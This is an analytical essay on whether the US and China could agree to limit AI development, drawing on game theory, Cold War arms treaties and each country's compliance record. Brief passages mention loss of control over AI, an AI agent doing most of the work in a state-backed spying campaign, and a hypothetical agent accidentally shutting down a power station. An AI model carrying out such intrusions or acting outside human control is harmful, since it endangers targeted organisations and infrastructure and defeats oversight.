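Inspections can provide some of this trust. They can also reduce the gain from cheating, because a country caught after a month has only a month's lead before the other starts racing again. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore compares AI agreements by how much the first country to break one would improve its chance of winning.

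Sometimes rivals gain nothing from a limit. Suppose that racing also brings each country 15 points of economic growth. Then each scores 3 if both race and 0 if both hold back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. In each round, each player gets 2 points if both are reckless and 1 if both are careful. They do better by both being careful only when the risk that builds up over the whole race exceeds about 13%.

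### Which case describes AI

Researchers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon call it one in the title of *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, while an essay on the forum LessWrong is titled *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what governments want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that each country cares about its strength relative to its rival's, and that defeat is an immediate threat while losing control of AI is a distant one. On those assumptions, any country that pauses alone loses, so both race.

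In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary the size of the winner's advantage. If two equal countries think the winner will take everything, their formulas imply that each should match the other's pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A country should pause while the other races only if it thinks a catastrophe would be about nine times as bad. But if the winner's advantage is only 30% of the maximum, each should match a pause however mild the catastrophe.

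The model also implies that the trailing country is harder to persuade, because the leader can pause and still expect to win. American opponents of a treaty fear the opposite. The result comes from the model's unusual assumption that someone eventually wins the race even if both countries pause. That assumption fits a slowdown that preserves the American lead. Under a fixed ceiling, China could catch up, and the United States would have more reason to refuse.

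Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the belief that AI could bring lasting dominance undermines the case for pursuing it. An AI system could overwhelm every rival military only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. A rival that saw this coming might attack or steal the system, and the few people in charge of it could take over their own country. The paper concludes that the risks grow with the prize, so governments still face a trust dilemma.

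In the worked example, Katzke and Futerman would be right if the chance of disaster from racing alone rose above 30%, because the prize of 30 points would no longer be worth the risk. Their argument will not persuade a government that expects AI to be both decisive and easy to control. They also describe how a frightened government might reason. If it sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own AI, but a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, it will go ahead.

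### Six limits on weapons

The table lists six agreements between the Soviet Union or Russia, the United States and, in some cases, many other countries.

| Agreement | What it banned or capped | What it still allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Held among its members |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | More than two missile defence sites each (one from 1974) | Missiles for attack | Lasted 30 years, with one major Soviet breach |
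| Interim Agreement, 1972 | New launchers for long-range missiles | More warheads on each missile | Largely held, but arsenals grew |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germ weapons | Vaccines and other defences | The Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft | Held for about 20 years and ended in 2019 |
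| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | Lasers that aim weapons or measure distance | Has held so far |

The test ban of 1963 dealt with a harm that the United States and the Soviet Union were doing to their own people, as fallout from nuclear tests was getting into milk and children's teeth in both countries. Neither could hide a test in the atmosphere for long, so each could tell whether the other was complying. Each gave up a convenient way to test but no type of weapon, and both went on to explode more bombs underground than they had in the air.

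A ban on underground nuclear tests would have had much greater drawbacks for the United States and the Soviet Union than the limits they accepted in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban would have required on-site inspections, and each visit was also a chance to spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while the United States wanted seven. The two sides failed to agree, and negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty.

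In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against missiles. Each expected that the other could defeat such a defence by building more missiles, which were cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them. The treaty allowed each side up to 200 interceptors, later 100. The United States shut down its only interceptor site within months of completing it. Satellites could count launch sites and large radars, and American satellites found a radar in Siberia that broke the treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

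The freeze on launchers was easier to accept because both sides left themselves free to add warheads. The United States already knew how to put several on one missile, and the Soviet Union was learning. A limit on AI training runs would have the same weakness if companies could get better models by other means.

Negotiations became much harder when one side seemed close to finding a decisive defence. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986, but the talks broke down over Reagan's planned missile shield, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recalls. Fear of a shield that did not exist was enough to block a deal. Soviet scientists argued that cheap countermeasures would defeat it, and early in 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles also restrict the shield. The two leaders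 signed the INF Treaty that December.

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Moscow gave up more but removed a serious danger, because American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes. Both sides could still destroy each other with other weapons. The treaty is the best precedent for McGuire's plan to apply pressure before negotiating. The United States had begun deploying its missiles in Europe in 1983, partly to make the Soviet Union give up its own. It later gave up those missiles, whereas McGuire would keep the chip controls out of any deal.

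Starting in 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. It also objected that the treaty did not bind China, which had built hundreds of missiles in the banned range. A two-country limit on AI would have the same weakness if a third country became a serious competitor.

### Why the germ weapons ban failed

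The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. President Richard Nixon's advisers thought that these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that a cheap weapon that could kill millions was more useful to poorer enemies. Giving them up was therefore the best policy for Washington whether or not Moscow did the same.

Soviet leaders joined the treaty and then expanded their own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. They saw military value in germ weapons, and many of them assumed that the Americans were cheating too. They had little fear of being caught, because the treaty provided for no inspections. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western intelligence learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected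 in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

Germ weapons are hard to inspect for because the same fermenter can make beer, a vaccine or a weapon. Daley says this later made it harder for governments to agree on inspections, though they also disagreed over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. The inspection talks collapsed in 2001.

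The Soviet programme gave Moscow no visible advantage over the United States, which could still rely on nuclear weapons and so could survive a secret breach. A secret AI project would be far more dangerous if a lead brought lasting dominance, so the same lack of checks would be much harder to accept.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers also has no inspections, but governments have complied with it. When they negotiated it, the US military was developing lasers that could damage eyes, and a Chinese state company was advertising one at arms fairs. But blinding enemy soldiers would not win a war, and every army's own soldiers were vulnerable to the same weapons. China joined in 1998 and the United States in 2009. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, which guide bombs and measure distances.

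### China's record in arms control

China denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud, since it would have stopped China from testing its first bomb in the air. China tested that bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. It gave up little by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, because the treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear powers and mainly stops other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

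The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would permanently stop nuclear testing, leaving China with much less data for designing new warheads than the United States. China had carried out only 45 tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States. It signed anyway, but it had kept testing during the negotiations and finished only in July 1996, two months before signing. Neither country has ratified the treaty, which is not in force.

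China's signature is the best evidence that it will accept a limit while it is behind, but it also suggests that Beijing may want to finish some work first. An AI agreement might therefore need to stop training in both countries on the same date. Otherwise, Chinese companies would have a reason to train as much as possible during negotiations.

China's compliance with the test ban is now in dispute. In February 2026 an American diplomat accused China of secret nuclear tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The same report says that China's arsenal has grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600.

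China refuses to discuss a cap on its nuclear arsenal. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said in February that China would not join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage" and that the United States and Russia should cut first. The United States and Russia have about 4,000 warheads each, according to estimates in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). A freeze at today's numbers would hold China at about 15% of the American total. An equal ceiling would be easier for China to accept, but it would let China build thousands more warheads unless the United States and Russia cut deeply.

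China has been quicker to agree to general principles. In January 2022 it joined the other four recognised nuclear powers in pledging that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", in the *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (The White House, 2022). Reagan and Gorbachev had used those words in 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty under which both countries destroyed missiles. The 2022 pledge led to no treaty, and China's arsenal kept growing.

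### Nuclear limits since February 2026

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Even so, American officials later assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

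Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States never formally replied. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Two countries in a trust dilemma might behave this way without a treaty, but either could abandon the limits with little warning.

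American officials want a new treaty that includes China and also covers Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. They argue that a limit shared with only one rival makes little sense when another is quickly building more weapons. Russia replies that a wider treaty should include Britain and France. Each added country has its own idea of a fair number of weapons, so a deal that is already hard for two countries becomes harder.

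In late September the Kremlin said US-Russia talks on a successor arms control treaty should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Trump, Xi and Putin promised at their Shenzhen summit in November to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and did not mention a treaty to reduce their arsenals. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

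### Talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon chooses a target and attacks it without a person approving the strike. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which contains the ban on blinding lasers. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating binding rules. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028. A group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress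 on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations in October.

Countries with different political systems have opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. At the previous review conference, in 2021, opponents included the United States, Japan, Australia, South Korea, India and Israel, as well as Russia. They thought autonomous weapons would react faster and keep soldiers out of danger, according to The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021). China said it was not against binding rules if countries first agreed on definitions.

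In 2018 China suggested limiting the term "lethal autonomous weapons" to weapons with features such as full autonomy and no way to stop them once launched. Few armies want a weapon like that, so China could support a ban and still build nearly everything it planned. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can.

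The same convention produced a laser ban in 1995 but has no binding rule on autonomous weapons, largely because armies value autonomous weapons more. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that militaries are already building more autonomy into their systems, often without revealing how much a person is involved in each attack. A state that gives up autonomous drones might lose battles to one that keeps them. The oral understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement would be easier to keep if it covered only rare decisions, such as starting a major operation, where a delay of a few minutes would do little harm.

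### How large the American lead in AI is

Estimates from 2026 put China's best models roughly six to nine months behind America's. But outsiders mostly compare released models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones they haven't released. The real gap could be larger or smaller, depending on how long each country's companies wait before releasing a model.

A lead in months is also a poor measure of power unless one knows how fast AI is improving. Suppose that AI systems double in ability every six months and China is six months behind. American systems will always be twice as good, but China will reach any given level six months later. This lead could matter a great deal in a war during those six months, but it would not last if the United States stopped improving its systems.

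Now suppose that better AI speeds up AI research, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes six months, the second three months, the third six weeks and the fourth about three weeks. After these four doublings, in a little over 11 months, American systems would be 16 times as good as at the start, while Chinese systems would not have finished their first doubling. A small lead might turn into lasting dominance this way, but only if research keeps accelerating. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments may slow the leader long before it becomes dominant.

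The expected value of a lead depends heavily on whether recursive self-improvement is possible. If it is, a limit is both more important and harder to keep. The best time to agree on a limit would be before either government is convinced that self-improvement will work and that its own country will achieve it first.

### What the two governments seem to believe

Although American officials talk about AI as a race that somebody will win, the government has permitted sales of H200 chips to China. It would hardly do so if it thought a few months' lead would permanently decide the balance of power.

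Official documents also suggest that the administration thinks largely about business. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the administration's 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, mentions China only twice and lacks a geopolitical perspective. Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit that year that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. If growth is the main aim, the United States may prefer to race rather than accept a shared limit, even if China would comply fully. That is the case in the worked example where both countries score higher by racing.

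Beijing also puts economic development first, but it worries about falling behind militarily. In 2021 its envoy told the UN weapons conference that China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. The phrase was aimed at the United States and shows that Chinese diplomats were at least willing to treat military superiority through AI as a goal a country might have.

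Trump's and Xi's conduct fits a belief that AI is extremely valuable better than a belief that the first country to build a certain system will rule forever, though it doesn't prove what either privately expects. The first belief leaves some room for agreement, though perhaps not yet for a ceiling. Daley thinks advance notice of large training runs could appeal to both governments if each expects the other to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last. A country in the lead that expected to stay there would have no reason to warn its rival.

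### Companies and open models

The worked example treats each country as one player, but private companies build the models. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it had not yet released, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. Dodge and Hochberg take this to mean that a single company can now outdo states at finding ways into computers. A government negotiating a limit would have to know about such models and make competing companies comply.

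A company's lead also does not always give its country a lead, because rival states can use the company's products. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work by itself, and about four of the attacks succeeded. American technology had given the group an ability that the United States would have wanted to keep from it.

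Open models shorten a lead further. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that could compete with American ones at many tasks and had reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. Within weeks, American and Chinese technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, had added the model to their services.

Open models make a bargain easier in one way and harder in another. If every breakthrough soon becomes an open model, each government gains less by racing ahead, and the two should find it easier to trust each other. But each release also gives people in other countries something to build on, and neither government can take it back. A limit on future training would leave those models in circulation, and the two governments might have to prevent new releases near the limit. That would hurt China, because open models have helped its companies win customers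 abroad.

### Shared accidents

Accidents can make a limit more attractive by changing what governments expect from a race. In the worked example, suppose a lead is worth 4 points but both governments put the risk from racing alone at 1%. Each then expects to gain 3 points by racing alone, so neither will hold back. If an accident convinced both that the risk was 10%, each would expect to lose 6 points by racing alone and would want to match the other's restraint.

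Both governments would have to change their minds. If only the American government did, it would still expect China to race and would probably race too. If both thought the winner would dominate permanently, a 10% risk would not be enough. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

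Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are already moving in this direction. They cite opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made developers share safety test results. The order is weak evidence now, because Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The break-in at Hugging Face and the intrusion in Australia are more recent, but the two governments responded only by promising to talk and to warn each other.

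Nuclear fallout was easier to act on than the harm from AI. Scientists could measure fallout, it fell on the countries that caused it, and nobody doubted where it came from. The harm from AI is mostly still a forecast. If an AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese power station, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack and decide that it needed stronger AI of its own, which would speed up the race.

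## Do democracies and one-party states keep agreements differently?

China has broken some agreements in secret and kept others. The United States has often left agreements openly after a change of president, and its courts have done little to stop it. This record only partly supports the argument of many Americans, who expect China to break a limit on technology, even one that suited both governments. They argue that in a democracy, courts can order the government to obey a treaty, journalists can expose a breach, and the opposition can campaign on it, while a ruling party that controls the courts and the press can ignore whatever it signed.

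Dodge and Hochberg, who reject any AI treaty, say China takes the benefits of its trade agreements and uses state power to stop other countries from enforcing China's obligations. Their only concrete case is the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, which is not an adequate test of the claim.

### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a negotiator as playing at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with the people at home whose support the negotiator needs. Putnam calls the set of deals that would win approval at home the "win-set". Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

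Suppose China would accept a ceiling on AI training if the United States lifted at least 40% of its chip controls, and the Senate would approve lifting up to 60%. Any deal between those figures is possible. If the Senate's maximum falls to 45%, a deal is still possible and will be better for the United States. If it falls to 35%, no deal is possible. Tough critics at home therefore strengthen a negotiator's bargaining position but make failure more likely. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators.

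Governments may need approval at home from groups other than voters and elected legislators. In 1930, Japan's armed forces had a special role in approving a naval treaty. Xi also needs generals, ministries, provincial governments and large companies to carry out a deal, or at least not to obstruct it. But a Chinese negotiator's claim of opposition at home is harder to check than an American's, because outsiders can count votes in the US Senate.

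Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break a promise it could keep, from involuntary defection, in which a leader wants to keep a promise but cannot get it approved or carried out at home. Americans who distrust China mostly fear voluntary defection, while foreign governments dealing with Washington have often feared the involuntary kind.

### Who can punish a leader

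*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis in which a domestic audience punishes a leader for backing down, and does so more severely the longer the public confrontation goes on. These "audience costs" make a leader's threats more believable. Scholars long assumed that voters could impose them more easily than anyone in an autocracy could, which would give democracies an advantage. The same reasoning could apply to public promises.

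But a leader's colleagues can punish him too. In 1964 Soviet party officials removed Nikita Khrushchev after securing the support of the secret police, which he did not control. Nearly all the other top officials kept their jobs.

The Militarized Interstate Disputes data set records threats and uses of force between countries, and can be used to compare how believable different regimes' threats are. If a government's threats are believable, other countries should respond less often with military moves of their own. The table gives the estimated chance of such a response between 1946 and 1999, after allowing for military strength, distance, alliances and the subject of the dispute.

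| Government making the threat | Chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party state | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | About 44% |
| Rule by one person | About 48% |

Single-party states made credible threats as well as democracies did. But the figures cover only threats, and a country that makes credible threats might still break treaties. Audience costs may also matter less than Fearon's model implies. The major crises since 1945 show hardly any sign of them, partly because leaders avoid making threats they cannot back out of.

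It is uncertain which row China belongs in now. Two of the criteria are whether the leader personally controls the security services and whether high office depends on his favour. China was a fairly clear single-party state in the decades after Mao. But Xi ended the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and between October 2025 and January 2026 the authorities expelled one of his two deputies on the commission that commands the armed forces and put the other under investigation. By these criteria, China has moved towards rule by one person.

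### Research on treaties and alliances

*Can You Trust a Dictator* (Chyzh, 2014) examines which governments sign international agreements and which comply with them. It found that most kinds of autocracy differed little from democracies, if at all. The exception was "bossism", in which one person dominates a ruling party. Bosses were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to keep them. Governments of every kind were also less likely to comply when the other party was a boss. If China under Xi fits this description, an American president might easily get China to sign, but both countries would then be more likely to break the agreement.

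Research on military alliances shows more of an advantage for democracies. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that countries honoured about 75% of their alliance commitments in wars between 1816 and 1944. Non-democracies broke them more often, but so did major powers, perhaps because breaking a commitment harms them less. The United States and China are both major powers. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* (Nieman and Gibler 2023) argues that a country's strategic position and opportunities to back out explain its reliability better than its institutions do.

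*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) tested whether countries become more likely to end an alliance early when a leader with a different base of support takes over. In alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001, non-democracies did. Democracies did not, even though an election can bring in a government that dislikes what the last one signed. But American alliances have usually had support from both parties, and a limit on AI might not.

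Other researchers have looked at cooperation more broadly. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, Leeds (1999) found that two democracies or two autocracies cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy. In *Beneath the Surface*, Leeds and Davis (1999) report that non-democracies tended to be less cooperative towards democracies between 1953 and 1978. Both results are discouraging for the United States and China, which are a mixed pair. But Mattes and Rodríguez (2014), who studied events from 1990 to 2004, found that single-party states were more cooperative than autocracies built around one leader.

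Trade may matter more than any of this. Tarlea and Weiler (2025), in *What Drives International Cooperation?*, counted how often pairs of countries took a common position in 1,567 documents from the World Trade Organization negotiations of 2000 to 2012. Democracies were more cooperative only with countries they traded with heavily, including autocracies. The United States and China trade a great deal, though each has been trying to depend less on the other for chips. Taking a common position is also much easier than obeying a treaty for decades.

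Governments choose what to sign, which weakens all such comparisons. A democracy that expects strict enforcement at home may stay out of a treaty it would find hard to keep, so its good record partly reflects caution. A lack of complaints also doesn't prove compliance. By the early 2010s, foreign investors had taken Canada to arbitration under investment treaties 15 times and Belarus not once, but Canada also had far more foreign investment. Individual cases show more about why governments kept or broke agreements.

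### China and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0, and China joined in 1991. Developing countries got about ten extra years to comply, and richer countries paid into a fund to cover developing countries' costs. In 1999 the fund promised China $150 million to close its factories making CFCs, the main group of these chemicals. China shut down nearly all of this production in 2007, more than two years early.

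In May 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and elsewhere reported that world emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although no country was supposed to be making it. Researchers then used measurements from islands in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using the chemical because it was cheap and worked well.

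Emissions from eastern China averaged about 7,200 tonnes a year from 2008 to 2012, then roughly doubled to 15,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2017. After the exposure, the government inspected foam factories and tightened its monitoring. By 2019 emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes.

There is no public evidence that Beijing approved the illegal production. It looks like involuntary defection by a government that could not, or did not, control small factories and local officials. The Communist Party may therefore not be able to make every Chinese company obey a limit. It can act quickly once it wants to, but the problem lasted about five years before foreigners exposed it. The illegal plants that China reported finding were too small to explain the emissions. Foam made in those years may still contain up to 112,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out over decades.

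The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when smugglers brought in thousands of tonnes of banned CFCs, so neither system prevented people from profiting from a banned product.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its companies compete. The pledge was not a treaty and did not cover ordinary spying. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking the year before, and in the weeks before the meeting American officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions.

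Chinese hacking of companies did fall. The American security firm FireEye counted more than 60 intrusions by suspected Chinese groups in one month in early 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in 2014, before the pledge. Xi was then reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who hacked for private profit, so he may have promised something he already wanted. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect.

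The improvement did not last. In November 2018 a senior official of the National Security Agency said China was well outside the terms of the pledge. A month later, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets for years in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation. By then the United States had put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, so China had less to gain from keeping the pledge.

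This is the most worrying precedent for an AI agreement, because stealing a rival's models would look much like the hacking that China had promised to stop. The victim may not notice a theft for months and may be unable to prove in public who ordered it.

### Trade rulings

China joined the WTO in 2001 and has lost many disputes there. It has usually changed the law or regulation that the judges found illegal. After losing a case over export limits on rare earths in 2014, for example, it abolished the quotas and export taxes the next year. Governments have rarely asked the WTO for permission to retaliate against China for allegedly ignoring a ruling. The United States did so in 2020, in a dispute over Chinese support for grain farmers. Several governments have taken the same step against the United States.

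Critics call this paper compliance, because China often does the minimum or acts too late to matter. The WTO ruled in 2012 that China discriminated against foreign companies that process card payments, but American Express didn't get its licence until 2020. By then, a Chinese company dominated the card market and most people paid by phone. China has also brought back export controls on rare earths as licences justified by national security. And a Chinese official can favour a local company with a telephone call, which WTO disputes can't address because they deal only with rules that outsiders can see.

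China did worse with a promise to buy American goods and services. In a trade deal signed in January 2020, it agreed to buy about $500 billion worth over two years, but bought only 58% of that. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, but the targets were also unrealistic from the start.

The American record at the WTO is no better. After Brazil won a case over American cotton subsidies, Congress kept most of the subsidies, and the United States paid Brazil $147 million a year not to retaliate. This was what Putnam calls involuntary defection, because the administration could not get Congress to do what the ruling required. American officials later blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals court, which stopped working in December 2019.

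China's clearest refusals to be bound by agreements concern territory and political control. In 2016 it rejected a ruling, made under a treaty it had ratified, against its claims in the South China Sea. A year later its foreign ministry said that the 1984 declaration on Hong Kong, a binding agreement with Britain, no longer had any practical significance. If Beijing came to see AI as equally vital to the party's hold on power, its better record in trade disputes would be a poor guide to whether it would keep an agreement on AI.

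### How the United States leaves

American withdrawals are usually legal and public. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002 because he wanted to build defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. He gave the six months' notice that the treaty required and did not cite any Russian violation as a reason. The Senate had approved the treaty in 1972 by 88 votes to 2, but it did not vote on the withdrawal. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case.

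President Obama never sent the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate, where it would have failed. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to those limits, but President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. Britain, France and Germany, all democracies, stayed in the deal, so democracy alone does not explain the American exit.

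American membership in the Paris climate agreement has changed with the president. The United States joined under Obama in 2016, left under Trump in 2020, rejoined under Biden in 2021, and left again under Trump in January 2026. That month Trump also announced that the United States would leave the agreement's parent convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Senate approval had kept the country in the convention longer, but it did not prevent a president from deciding to leave.

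American courts have not always enforced treaties that are still in effect, either. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the treaty rights of 51 Mexicans on death row because police had not told them they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to review the cases. Texas refused, and in 2008 the Supreme Court sided with Texas because Congress had passed no law making the ruling binding in American courts. Texas then executed one of the men.

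Presidents have also signed treaties that the Senate never approved, including the nuclear test ban of 1996 and the Kyoto climate protocol. China likewise signed the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. An unratified treaty can still restrain governments. The United States and the Soviet Union broadly observed the limits in SALT II, their 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, until 1986, although the Senate never voted on it.

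An open withdrawal is less dangerous to a rival than secret cheating because it gives the rival time to respond. But a Chinese leader asked to close data centres for a decade would have to consider that the United States would hold at least two presidential elections in that time.

### Quick to impose, quick to reverse

A one-party government can restrict its companies very fast. On 30 August 2021, Chinese regulators announced that people under 18 could play online games for only three hours a week, and the rule took effect two days later. The companies had no realistic way to challenge it in court.

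China can reverse policies just as quickly. In December 2023, regulators published draft limits on spending in online games, and shares of the two largest game companies lost about $80 billion. Within weeks, the draft had disappeared from the regulator's website. China also kept strict COVID-19 controls for nearly three years, then dropped most of them within a few days in December 2022, after street protests and as the virus spread despite the controls.

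An order from a one-party government does not guarantee obedience. In early 2021, China hosted nearly half of the world's Bitcoin mining, which uses large halls of computers. It banned mining that year, and its recorded share fell to zero in July. By September its share was back above 20%, according to estimates by Cambridge University, as miners carried on in secret. To enforce a limit on AI training, the government would also have to find large numbers of computers, though advanced AI chips are easier to trace than mining machines.

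American limits usually take longer than Chinese ones because Congress has to pass a law, and companies can ask judges to suspend it. The same obstacles make a law harder to repeal, so a limit in an American statute might outlast one in a Chinese regulation. But the president still has to be willing to enforce it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned. Trump then suspended enforcement for about a year while he arranged a sale. Limits set by executive order are weaker still, because the next president can revoke them, as Trump did with Biden's AI order.

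### Debate in the open and under supervision

Americans can argue about limits on AI in public, and the losing side can keep arguing, whereas in China the state decides how far such an argument may go. For example, the journalist Chai Jing released *Under the Dome*, a documentary about air pollution, in February 2015. The new environment minister praised it, and people watched it well over 100 million times within days. The authorities had it removed from Chinese websites about a week after its release.

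Chinese experts can speak freely when their views do not embarrass the government. More than 120 Chinese scientists publicly condemned He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment within a day of the news. Chinese scientists have also called for red lines in AI, but one who claimed that a state-backed laboratory was already breaking an agreed limit would be taking a much greater risk.

If American and Chinese companies broke an agreed limit equally often, journalists and whistleblowers would expose more of the American breaches, which would distort the evidence about compliance. Americans would know more about their own side's cheating than about China's, and Beijing could cite it. The United States also keeps secrets. Most Americans did not learn that their government was collecting their telephone records in bulk until Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013.

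The difference in openness also affects bargaining. Chinese diplomats can follow the American debate, meet senators and place articles in American newspapers. American diplomats see only the part of the Chinese debate that the party allows to be public, so they may miss serious opposition to a deal or support for it.

### Features that helped under either system

Agreements lasted better when powerful domestic groups already wanted them. At an economic summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil. Carter kept his promise even though the Germans and Japanese had acted more than six months earlier and he could have backed out. Putnam attributes this partly to officials in each government who had favoured the policy from the start, and partly to the political damage that reneging would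 have caused. The Montreal Protocol had similar support from large chemical companies, which expected to sell the replacements for CFCs. A ceiling on AI would need similar supporters, perhaps among companies that are behind the leaders or make their money from applying existing models.

It also helped if outsiders could detect a breach without the violator's cooperation. Researchers could sample the air over a Korean island without Beijing's permission, and China acted once the results were public. Outsiders had no such way to check the hacking pledge. Breaches of a ceiling on computing power would be harder to detect than those emissions but easier than breaches of the hacking pledge.

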